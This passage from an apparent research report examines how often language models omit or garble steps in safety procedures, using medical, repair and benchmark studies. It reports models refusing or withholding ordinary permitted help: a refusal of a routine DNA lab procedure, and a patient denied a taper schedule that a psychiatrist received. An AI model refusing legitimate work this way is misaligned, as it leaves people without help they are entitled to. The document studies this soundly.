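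The other two faults produced reminders that should not have appeared. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, and many users reported the problem immediately. Users also complained almost at once when the system urged doctors to prescribe antiplatelet drugs to patients who were already taking them. Four cases from one hospital are too few to estimate a rate, and a software reminder is not a written procedure. Still, a similar contrast is likely with the press, because a fitter will probably complain about a nonsensical instruction but has nothing to complain about when an instruction is missing.

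### How copies carry the fault

People usually adapt a good document for another site, translate it, turn it into slides or shorten it to fit on a card, and the jobs done from each copy add to N.

In South Australia, an error in one hospital's protocol reached a second hospital within days. In July 2014 the Royal Adelaide Hospital updated its protocol for older patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The protocol should have specified the drug cytarabine twice a day on three days of the cycle, but a typing error made it once a day. According to the limbic, an Australian medical news site, the head of haematology missed the error, and the protocol went onto an intranet that Flinders Medical Centre also used. A follow-up email gave the correct dose, but none of the clinicians who received it noticed the discrepancy. The health minister told the Parliament of South Australia in *Chemotherapy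 Treatment Error* (2016) that five patients at each hospital received half the intended number of doses over six months. Four of the ten died, and the deputy coroner could not determine whether the underdosing had contributed.

InDaily's *Inquiry finds multiple failures in SA chemo bungle* (2015) reports that the inquiry into that error also found a similar typing error in a lymphoma protocol, which had potentially affected nine patients between 2005 and 2015. Only one of the nine had received too little of the drug. If staff treated all nine from the faulty protocol, they got the dose right eight times, presumably from their own knowledge. That is close to the assumed c of 0.9, although nine patients are too few to establish the rate elsewhere. The fault also did little damage and remained for a decade, which fits the arithmetic of discovery.

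A procedure written from a template starts with the template's faults. The nearest equivalent in hospitals is the electronic order set, which fills in the dose and frequency when a doctor selects a drug. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study at two hospital sites, found that doctors sometimes accepted the proposed order inadvertently, and pharmacists then had to correct it. One physician guessed that 30–40% of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the standard one. The standard orders there were sound in themselves but wrong for the particular patient, much as a lockout template for presses without accumulators would be wrong for a press with one. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* adds that rarely used drug regimens carry more risk because staff lack the experience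 to catch a near miss.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a committee of the US Congress compared the spill response plans of five oil companies. *Markey holds hearing with top oil CEOs* (Office of Senator Markey, 2010) reports that the plans were 90% identical, and that BP's and three others referred to protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf of Mexico for three million years. The copying was easy to notice because the error was in the text. If the shared text had instead left out a necessary measure, all five plans would have lacked it, and comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

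Copied text is very common where people have measured it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

It is harder to show that copying causes omissions. For *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (2026), Grattan, Florig and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 notes from one intensive care unit against test results, orders and drug records. They found 521 errors, in 86% of the notes. Of these errors, 61% were omissions and 17% were in the unit's safety checklist. But notes with a larger share of copied text did not have more omissions. They had only more out-of-date statements, and that correlation was weak (0.22). A single reviewer made the checks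 and looked only at copied passages, so there is no error rate for freshly typed text to compare with. The study is good evidence that copied documents contain many omissions, but poor evidence that copying caused them. For a procedure, the more relevant worry is that a copy will be missing whatever steps the original was missing.

**Translations and shortened checklists** can repeat old gaps and add new ones. The release step missing from the faulty press sheet would also be missing from an accurate translation, and a careless translation could drop that step even from a correct sheet. Some evidence on how much content language models lose when rewriting comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which had 19 models make an edit and then undo it, for example splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again. A perfect model would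 return the original document. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content.

A company that has a model translate a procedure once is closer to the start of that experiment, where the best three models scored between 94 and 97 out of 100 after a single round trip. About 80% of the losses came from occasional round trips that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, while other round trips were nearly perfect. A drop that large occurred in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% for GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. A reviewer who spot-checks a few translated procedures could therefore easily see only good ones.

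Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly left it in place but garbled it, so a good model may be more likely to get a torque value wrong than to drop a line. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local ones, which is a concern for anyone condensing a long procedure into a card. These models are already old, though, and scores in OpenAI's series had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. In the newer *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits to Word files, missing elements accounted for only 7 of the 59 incorrect documents that Claude Opus 5 produced, and these were mostly parts of equations. Wrong settings were over three times as common.

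**Training material** is a route supported only by argument, but it is worrying because it changes c as well as N. Experienced fitters learned to bleed the accumulator before the sheet existed, while their successors learn the job from slides based on the sheet. If the share of jobs on which somebody compensates falls from 90% to 50% as the older fitters retire, the average wait for a dangerous coincidence falls from 1,000 jobs to 200. Injuries would start on a machine with a long safe record and an unchanged procedure, and the plant might well blame the new fitters.

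**Approved documents fed back to a model** may be the most distinctive way a missing step spreads. A company that wants drafts in its house style will give the model its existing procedures to work from. If the approved lockout sheet for one press lacks the release step, the model may leave that step out of the next ten sheets. A reviewer who compares a new draft with the old sheet will find that they match. Grattan and colleagues mention a similar concern about language models that work from copied clinical notes, but they did not test it. A model might instead detect the missing step and add it, so it is unclear how often the omission spreads this way.

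### Many companies, one model

The same gap can appear in companies that have never exchanged a document, if they all ask the same model. Economists and computer scientists study this as algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off because the errors coincide, even if the algorithm is better than the alternatives each of them has. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes later work by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same individuals.

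Most of this research concerns choices about people, such as whom to hire. Only part of it applies to written procedures, because employers compete for applicants, while one plant's lockout sheet doesn't affect another plant's fitters. If a shared model omits steps less often than the writers it replaces, the expected number of unsafe jobs goes down, even if the same omission appears at many plants at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with crops, where planting a single species risks losing the whole harvest.

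The wider spread of outcomes does carry over, and so does the loss of a useful comparison. Two plants that wrote their sheets separately can compare them and notice that only one mentions the accumulator. That works less well if both sheets came from the same model, though how much less depends on what the users typed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programmers in data-science contests, found that the programmers' choices converged on common defaults when they left them to the model but stayed varied when they made them themselves. By analogy, a safety officer who tells the model about the accumulator should get a sheet that fits the press. Officers who type only "hydraulic press" will all get a sheet for the model's default press, perhaps with the same step missing.

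### One correction for everyone

Defenders of shared documents reply, with good reason, that one correction can protect everyone who uses the same procedure. The South Australian coroner drew that conclusion from the chemotherapy case. According to the limbic, he recommended replacing each hospital's separate protocols with state-wide ones.

The assumed numbers support him, on one condition. In this hypothetical example, ten plants have the same press, and each procedure has a 2% chance of lacking the release step. A plant whose procedure lacks the step discovers the gap only at its first dangerous coincidence, after an average of 100 unsafe jobs.

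| Arrangement | Chance that any plant has the gap | Unsafe jobs if the gap exists | Expected unsafe jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant writes its own procedure | 18% | about 100 per faulty plant | 20 |
| All share one, but each learns only from its own accidents | 2% | about 1,000 | 20 |
| All share one, and the first accident corrects it everywhere | 2% | about 100 | 2 |

Sharing the document lowers the expected number of unsafe jobs only if the plants also share what they learn, in which case the number falls by a factor of ten. The plants also discover the missing step sooner, because ten plants doing 250 jobs a year each complete 1,000 jobs in about five months. A shared procedure may also get a more careful review than ten separate ones would.

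The reminder for amiodarone patients shows how well central correction can work. The hospital fixed the fault the day after Wright and colleagues traced it. Because there was only one copy of the rule, the reminder started appearing again for every patient who needed it, without anyone having to read an email about the change.

The chemotherapy protocol shows the many ways a correction can fail when people have to pass it on. A pharmacist at Flinders queried the dose within days of the update, but a consultant there replied that the protocol was correct. The regulator later concluded that if the consultant had asked the protocol's author, nine of the ten patients would more than likely have received the right dose. In January 2015 another pharmacist's query established the error. The next day a secretary emailed the haematology clinicians that the dose was now twice daily, without mentioning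 that the old version had been a mistake or that it had affected patients. According to the limbic, clinicians at Flinders overlooked the email. Two days after it was sent, the tenth patient received too little. Flinders's head of haematology didn't hear about the error until a weekly meeting on 11 February.

A company that relies on central correction needs a named owner for each procedure, who takes queries from every site and checks them against something other than the document. The owner has to say plainly what was wrong, so that people can review jobs already done. The owner also has to withdraw the old version, not just announce a new one. The coroner advised against using email for protocol changes, except in very specific circumstances.

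The owner also needs a list of the copies, which most companies would probably struggle to produce. In *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals*, a nurse describes suddenly remembering that information just entered elsewhere also had to go into a spreadsheet. For the press, the copies might include a Spanish translation, a laminated card, a set of training slides and a folder of examples for the language model. If there are twelve copies and a correction has a 90% chance of reaching each one, the chance that it reaches all twelve is 28%. If the correction misses the folder of examples, the model may keep drafting new procedures from the old text.

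## How often do language models leave out or garble steps, and why?

The last section's estimate of unsafe jobs assumed a 5% chance, *q*, that a draft lacks a safety-critical step. The available studies don't measure *q* for lockout sheets, but they do measure how often models get everyday instructions wrong and how often they leave necessary actions out of medical advice. That evidence suggests 5% is not an unreasonably high guess.

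### A test with 7,000 everyday tasks

For How2Everything, released in February 2026, Chang and colleagues collected 980,000 web tutorials on 14 topics, including cooking, law, electronics and industrial work, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract the steps. They then filtered out procedures that had fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, depended on a particular brand or website, or had steps that could go in any order. About 351,000 procedures remained, and the researchers took 500 from each topic to make How2Bench, a test of 7,000 items.

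The model under test receives a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps. It must write each step as a short sentence with one main action. Another language model then compares the result with the procedure from the web and looks for a critical failure. Chang and colleagues define this as an omission, an extraneous action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure bad enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable. Harmless differences don't count, such as a different gift message when the task is to make a terracotta pot as a gift.

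A model's score is the percentage of its procedures that have no critical failure:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.2 |

Even GPT 5 got about one procedure in three badly wrong. The published scores only cover models up to 2025, and current models would very likely do better.

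Industrial tasks and electronics were harder than most other topics, even after Chang and colleagues accounted for the number of steps and resources. One version of Qwen3 8B scored 60 on education and jobs but 26 on industrial tasks. The average over all topics therefore probably overstates how well the models write maintenance procedures.

Longer procedures also failed more often. For GPT 5, each additional step multiplied the odds of a sound procedure (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.85. At that rate, adding six steps to a procedure with a 68% chance of success (odds of 2.1 to 1) would reduce that chance to 44% (odds of about 0.8 to 1). The odds fell more per step for the weaker models. Part of the effect is due to longer tasks tending to be more complicated, and How2Bench stops at 15 steps, so these results can't be reliably extended to a forty-step shutdown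 procedure.

### The missing thirty days

One How2Bench task is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment by the required legal procedure. The procedure from the web has five steps:

1. Write to all the co-owners with the conditions of sale.
2. Have a notary draw up a document that includes those conditions.
3. Send the document to every co-owner and get a receipt from each.
4. Wait 30 days for the co-owners to say whether they want to buy the share.
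5. Sell to a third party.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote five steps, in which the seller engages a notary to draft the notice, sends it and keeps the postal receipt, has the notary prepare the sale agreement, signs it, and collects the registered document. The vocabulary is right and the order is plausible, but the seller never waits for an answer, so the co-owners lose their chance to buy. The faulty press sheet has the same kind of gap. The required number of steps may have contributed, since Gemini used the last one for collecting paperwork and had none left for the wait.

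Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5 both kept a waiting period but didn't state that it lasts 30 days. The judge passed both, which is defensible because the task doesn't name a country and the length of the period presumably depends on local law. A seller who doesn't know the law would still have to look up the length.

### Five ways to spoil a procedure

Chang and colleagues read a small sample of the outputs and found that most errors fell into five types, but did not give a count for each.

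- **Missing actions**, such as the 30-day wait.
- **Missing values.** A recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker gave no cooking time for the glaze and didn't explain when the lid should be on.
- **Wrong values** for an important setting.
- **Unsafe or invalid actions.**
- **Contradictions between steps.** The reader cuts a board into five equal pieces, for instance, and later has to put the largest piece on top.

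The press sheet might include the instruction to bleed the accumulator but omit the gauge reading at which it is safe to continue. A wrong value on the sheet could be worse than a missing step, because the fitter would check the gauge against it and go ahead with confidence. Laban and colleagues found that the strongest models tend to garble text rather than delete it when editing documents. If the same is true when they write procedures, errors of this sort may make up a growing share of those that remain.

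Models occasionally refused to give steps, as GPT 5 did for a routine laboratory procedure that copies a ring of DNA. A refusal counts as a critical failure on How2Bench, but it is the least dangerous kind, because nobody will approve and issue one as a procedure.

### How far the scores can be trusted

How2Bench is only a rough guide to controlled procedures. Its filters removed tasks tied to a particular make of equipment, but most maintenance procedures are written for one. Real procedures also contain warnings, notes and tolerances that don't fit into a fixed number of one-sentence steps. Without those limits, a model might well include a step it dropped under How2Bench's rules. But it would often lack the list of resources that How2Bench provides, and that list sometimes reveals a step.

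The scores also depend on the judge. The standard judge agrees with the majority of human annotators about 80% of the time, and some other judge models give noticeably lower scores, although the ranking stays the same. In the DNA task, neither Gemini's nor Claude's procedure gave temperatures, times or the number of cycles for the heating programme. The judge failed Gemini's procedure for this omission, where the programme was described as "optimized for whole plasmid amplification", but passed Claude's, which called for "appropriate cycling conditions".

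So the ranking of models and the effect of length are more reliable than the 68% figure. Chang and colleagues warn that a score cannot replace expert review where safety is at stake.

### Tidy lists come before correct ones

The Allen Institute for AI provides copies of its OLMo models saved at different points in training, so Chang and colleagues could follow how the ability to write procedures develops. They tracked the score for valid procedures along with signs of poor formatting, such as a wrong number of steps or a repeated step.

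The larger OLMo 3 model's formatting was close to its best after about 5% of the first and longest stage of training. At that point, 2.4% of its procedures had the wrong number of steps, compared with 1.7% at the end of all training. Between those two points, the share of procedures without a critical failure rose from 13% to 42%. The other four OLMo models the team followed showed the same broad pattern.

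People reasonably treat a neat document as a sign of care, because a human writer who numbers every step, starts each with a verb and keeps to the house format has probably also thought about the content. Language models learn to produce this format early and easily, so it gives a reviewer very weak evidence that the steps are complete.

### Instructions that can hurt somebody

The clearest figures on omissions come from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from real messages in which doctors asked specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 across all the cases, by how much good or harm they would do. Leaving out an action the patient badly needs therefore counts as an error, as does recommending a dangerous one.

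For the main results, the team tested 20 general models and four clinical tools, mostly in May and June 2026. The clinical tools search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and every system did better than doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases.

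Wu and colleagues caution that their automatic grader was strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a specialist would fill in some of those gaps. The strictness still seems about right for a controlled procedure, because a beginner can't be expected to carry out a step that the document only implies.

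If *q* covered the same range as these error rates and the other assumed values stayed the same, the expected number of unsafe jobs would be between about 2 and 20, compared with 4 at a *q* of 5%. This is only an indication of how much the choice of system matters, because medical advice differs from a lockout sheet.

Repair advice is closer to a fitter's work. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Experienced technicians wrote reference answers, and a model judge scored the six models' answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but all six made substantial errors in diagnosing circuit boards and in deciding what to do first.

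Two of the common faults also apply to factory procedures. Models gave generic computer troubleshooting routines that left out a critical next action, and they often recommended risky recovery steps before the user had secured the data. In the second case, every step may be present and correct, but the order causes the damage. OSHA fixes the order of its six lockout elements for a similar reason. Answers in Bangla were also generally worse than answers in English, and plants that draft procedures in a language with less training text may have the same problem.

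AI systems often both omit and invent information when they reconstruct laboratory protocols. In *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026), ten AI systems each reconstructed ten common DNA sequencing protocols. Of the 100 reconstructions, 88 lacked information that the system could have recovered and 77 contained unsupported additions, so at least 65 had both faults. In 24, the system got an operation or its target wrong. The standard was strict, since all 100 differed from the reference in some way, and the systems were reconstructing protocols rather than writing instructions for staff. Still, these figures suggest that a draft with an invented step is probably missing something as well, which a reviewer may overlook after removing the invented step.

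*PRISM* (2026), which describes a system for refining laboratory protocols, cites a recent laboratory safety test in which leading models failed to identify critical hazards in more than 30% of realistic scenarios. A model is unlikely to include a step to address a hazard it has not identified.

A high average score can hide serious errors. For *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), experts rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 100 questions about operating factory equipment for composite materials. The answers averaged 4.14 out of 5, but the experts also noted "several critical errors on safety-related settings". A specialised assistant averaged 4.58 and made fewer critical errors. GPT-4o is long out of date, but averages can hide errors in newer models' answers too.

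For assembly instructions, the six-part demonstration by D'Souza and colleagues gives no error rate.

### Right once, or right every time

Staff at a plant considering a model will probably judge it by reading two or three procedures it has written. They may learn very little from these about the next fifty.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on some of the newest models. The researchers, from Google, wrote 136 groups of four questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions in a group differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a single answer is right, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions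 in a group four times.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models answered correctly 96–98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of groups. Small differences in single-try accuracy become large differences in how often a model gets all 16 right.

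Consistency matters more for procedures than for chat. Someone who gets a poor answer in a chat can ask again, but when a company approves a model's draft of a procedure, people follow that one attempt on every job. A company also needs many sound drafts. If each draft has a 98% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that fifty drafts are all sound is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

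Asking the same question again doesn't always help. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time on one try and at least once in four tries only 97.9% of the time, so when it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong on every try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

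A small change to the question made more difference. In most of the groups that gave the top 12 models trouble, a model had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Two safety officers who describe the same press slightly differently might therefore get different sheets, one with the release step and one without it. Different models also tended to fail the same version of a question, as 15 of the 18 models did in one group about spatial relations. Companies that use rival models may therefore be less protected from shared gaps than they think.

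In about 40% of the cases the researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small are hard to spot because everything around them is correct, as when a torque value has one wrong digit.

These rates don't carry over directly to written procedures. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the test is harder for models than ordinary use. Visual perception errors also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the top nine models got all 16 answers right 83–97% of the time. The visual errors matter if an engineer uploads a photograph of the press or a diagram of its hydraulic lines, because the most common one was misjudging a position, direction or path. Kelly and colleagues did not test engineering drawings.

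Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and this setting also affects how many errors they make. At low effort, the share of groups in which GPT-6.2 Astra got everything right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort mostly hurt performance on tasks that involve following rules and handling symbols, and had very little effect on tasks with pictures. A firm that chooses the fastest setting to save money on drafting may get more omissions, although nobody has measured this for procedures.

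### Causes with some evidence behind them

When a prompt leaves out facts about the site, such as whether a press has an accumulator, the model can only guess them. The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025) describes an example from the university's Department of Chemical Engineering and Biotechnology, where staff work with pathogens, high-powered lasers and superconducting magnets. The department's communications team asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of a simple experiment with hydrochloric acid and gave no other context. ChatGPT wrote one for a secondary school, which placed the work in a "School Science Laboratory" and recommended disposing of the acid according to school or local guidelines.

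The department's safety manager, Jessica Fitzgibbon, concluded that AI isn't specific enough for risk assessments and can't describe research that nobody has done before. The second point may be true, but this trial can't support it, because nobody told ChatGPT anything about the research. The trial does show that a model may fill a gap in the request with a typical setting and proceed as if the user had supplied it, but one prompt in 2025 can't show how often that happens. The fairly obvious remedy here is to give the model the facts, as D'Souza and colleagues do with the engineering record.

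**Pressure towards brevity.** Wu and colleagues found that general models gave better medical advice when the prompt asked them to be complete and set a target of either 200 or 500 words. The models must therefore have been able to supply some of the actions they had left out. This evidence is somewhat limited, because the score combines omissions with wrong recommendations, and the same prompts made the specialised clinical tools perform worse.

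In the How2Bench study, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write better procedures and rewarded it for staying close to the length of the originals. Its score rose from 39 to 49. In an early run without the length reward, its procedures grew to about one and a half times the original length and its score reached 67. But the researchers had also found that padding a procedure, with no intended change of content, could raise its score. Some of the gain from 49 to 67 therefore probably comes from the judge's bias towards long answers. The rest may come from steps and values that the shorter procedures left out, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

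A hard limit on length can remove all of an answer or just its end. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a test of medical advice, limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, almost always because it had used up the limit. An answer that stops early is harder to notice than an empty one, particularly if it happens to stop at the end of a sentence. A lockout sheet cut short in this way could lose its final step, verifying isolation.

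Models sometimes withhold steps out of caution. Gringras mainly studied whether models withhold information from patients that they give to doctors. In one case, a patient had taken the sedative alprazolam for three years, had ten days of pills left and couldn't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule for reducing the dose, Claude Opus refused in all five graded answers, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. It gave a schedule all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

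Five models showed this pattern on average across 22 pairs of cases. In a closer check of some of the pairs, the models were about 13 percentage points less likely to give laypeople the actions that conflict with safety training, but there was no significant difference for other necessary actions. This makes caution a more convincing explanation than ignorance. However, the two versions of each case differ in wording and detail as well as in who is asking. Gringras also designed the cases to provoke a conflict between caution and helpfulness, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

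A model writing a workplace procedure might leave out how to handle a dangerous substance because the request seems to come from an amateur. GPT 5's refusal of the DNA procedure suggests this can happen with ordinary professional work. An open refusal at least alerts the user, but if the model replaces the difficult step with advice to consult a specialist, the document looks complete.

**Failure to use what the model has read.** A model may omit a step even if it saw that step in training. Chang and colleagues tested something close to this by including certain web pages up to ten times in a late stage of training two models. The models learned to predict the text of those pages almost perfectly, but their scores on procedures taken from the pages rose by at most 3 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger, compared with models that had not seen the pages at that stage.

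Training that rewards valid procedures, by contrast, raised the scores of three other models by more than 10 points each. So models omit steps partly because of how they use their knowledge, and developers can reduce these omissions. A draft may still omit a step that appears in a manual that was probably in the model's training data.

### Causes that remain inferences

The most plausible untested cause is that some practical knowledge has never been written down. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of repair technicians, who rely heavily on rules of thumb and local knowledge and learn much of their trade by watching others. The evidence that such knowledge exists is good, but its link to omissions in model drafts is still an inference, though a short one. A test would have to compare drafts for tasks whose tricks of the trade are in print with drafts for similar tasks whose tricks are not,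 and the published studies don't do that.

Models may also blend rules from several jurisdictions. The web contains safety rules from many countries, often in the same language and with similar terms. A model that writes a lockout sheet for a plant in Ireland might follow OSHA's six elements, because so much training material discusses them, and add a phrase from a British guide. The result could read well and still lack something Irish law requires. No study in the available evidence measures how often this happens.

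In the apartment sale, GPT 5 and Claude responded to the same uncertainty by instead leaving the waiting period without a number, which avoided tying the procedure to one legal system. ChatGPT did much the same at Cambridge when it referred to "school/local" guidelines. This avoids stating a false rule but leaves the reader to find the correct one. A reviewer who assumes that somebody else will fill in the local requirement may approve a sheet without it.

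Finally, models often answer when they should ask for missing details. A competent engineer asked for "a lockout procedure for a hydraulic press" would want to know which press it was and whether it stored pressure. ChatGPT chose a type of laboratory instead of asking the Cambridge team what kind they had. Kelly and colleagues found a related problem in about 8% of wrong answers, where the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail.

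How much this contributes to omissions is still unknown. How2Bench and Humanity's First Exam both allow the model only one reply, so a question in place of an answer would count as a failure. Many current models can ask for missing details when a user lets them, and a user can tell them to do so before they write the procedure. Neither test can show whether they would ask about the accumulator.

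## Are model drafts worse than what people write?

People also write faulty procedures. A person made the typing error in the South Australian chemotherapy protocol, and managers at Texas City certified an outdated start-up procedure every year. Even if a model leaves a safety-critical step out of one draft in twenty, a plant deciding whether to use it has to compare its drafts with whatever the fitters would otherwise work from. That may be an expert's sheet, a copy of somebody else's, or no written procedure.

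### The case for model drafting

Many companies have more procedures than their staff can maintain. The Safety Mag's *The human-AI symphony* describes organisations with thousands of them, many outdated or vague enough to cause errors, and nobody with time to fix them. By contrast, a small workshop with one press and no safety department may never have written a lockout sheet, and a model can draft one in minutes.

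Models can also find gaps that professionals overlook. A practitioner writing in The Safety Mag uploaded draft policies and ISO 45001, the international standard for managing workplace safety, to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from the user's documents. The tool found missing requirements that experienced safety professionals had not noticed, particularly on consulting workers. The practitioner also reports that a manufacturing client saved 15 days of policy writing. These are anecdotes, with no count of the gaps the tool missed or its false alarms.

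The story about worker consultation is still plausible, because the standard stated the requirement and the tool only had to detect that the draft lacked it. The same method should work on the faulty press sheet if somebody uploads OSHA's rule, which includes the missing step. The method would not reveal the second accumulator behind this press's guard, which no standard mentions.

Lucian D'Arco, who oversees the safety of 700 construction workers in Norway, gives a more mixed account in *AI* (2025), an article from NEBOSH, a British body that awards safety qualifications. D'Arco uses AI assistants to review method statements, which set out how a contractor will do a job safely, and has loaded about 150 earlier sets for them to work from. Reviews that used to take hours now take a fraction of the time. But D'Arco also describes having to send a document back when the assistant hasn't correctly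 reviewed the section on hot work, such as welding. This is another anecdote, and it depends on a manager who already knows what the review should contain.

### Omissions in doctors' notes

Few researchers have counted what people leave out of the documents they write. Some of the best figures come from medicine, where a recording or transcript of a consultation shows what the note should contain. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to see how different prompts affected notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

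Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes left out. The second percentage looks reassuringly small partly because it counts every sentence spoken, including those that nobody would put in a note. Errors per note are easier to compare with human work:

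| Errors per note | All 450 notes | Best structured prompt | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or wrong statements | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Omissions | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4 |

Asgari and colleagues take their human baseline from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues. By these figures, GPT-4 invented less than doctors do and left out about as much. With the best prompt, it left out considerably less. But the team revised that prompt several times and compared successive versions on the same consultations, so it might do worse on new ones. Everyone on the team also worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

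One of the 18 experiments offers a fairer comparison, because members of the company's clinical team wrote their own notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions. For missing steps, this result is less encouraging than the comparison with the earlier study.

The doctors also marked an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Unsupported statements were more likely to be major (44%) than omissions (17%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%). Wu and colleagues found a similar share of omissions among the severe errors in medical advice.

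The choice of prompt greatly affected the number of major omissions. Revising one structured prompt cut them from 61 to none across 25 notes. Asking the model to extract a list of facts before writing the note resulted in 47, compared with 24 with an ordinary prompt. A company that tries only one prompt is therefore mostly testing that prompt, and the result is weak evidence of whether models are better or worse than its writers.

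Writing a procedure differs from summarising a consultation in a way that probably favours people. Everything that belongs in a consultation note is in the transcript, so the model only has to select and condense it. The facts that belong in a lockout sheet come partly from manuals, partly from the machine itself and partly from what the fitters know, and the model has only those that somebody gives it. A good score on notes therefore shows that a model can retain the information it has, but is little evidence of how well it will do when information is missing.

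Finished products can also do much worse than a model working from a clean transcript. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study of 11 AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a scribe or a clinician had written each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit. In the worst case, a patient with back pain, the humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026). The scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness.

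Some of that deficit may come from mishearing. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians heard the same recordings, so the comparison is a fair test of the products, but it doesn't show how much of the deficit came from mishearing and how much from the writing. An AI tool would probably have similar trouble with a fitter's walk-through dictated beside a running compressor.

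### Text that resembles an expert's

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared engineering documents written by models with ones written by experts. The expert documents came from a US Defense Acquisition University teaching case about Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that finds mines and attacks targets. A team of systems engineers had already written the vehicle's planning documents. The researchers split these into 52 short passages and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude to write each one, given a description of the vehicle and a specific request.

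The researchers used an automatic measure called MAUVE to score how closely the models' text resembled the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. With general requests, all three models scored close to 0, and adding detail about the content barely raised the scores. When the researchers also specified how long each answer should be, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Since specifying length changed the scores this much, MAUVE does not measure whether the engineering is right.

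The researchers then read the highest-scoring set, which Claude had written, against the experts' version. They found three recurring kinds of failure:

- **Premature requirements.** At a stage when the document should describe what users need, Claude fixed detailed specifications, such as an operating range of −20 to +60 °C, without any analysis behind them.
- **Unsupported numbers.** Claude put the maximum cost of one vehicle at $383 million, where the experts had $0.6 million. It then gave $25 million as the maximum cost of owning the whole fleet.
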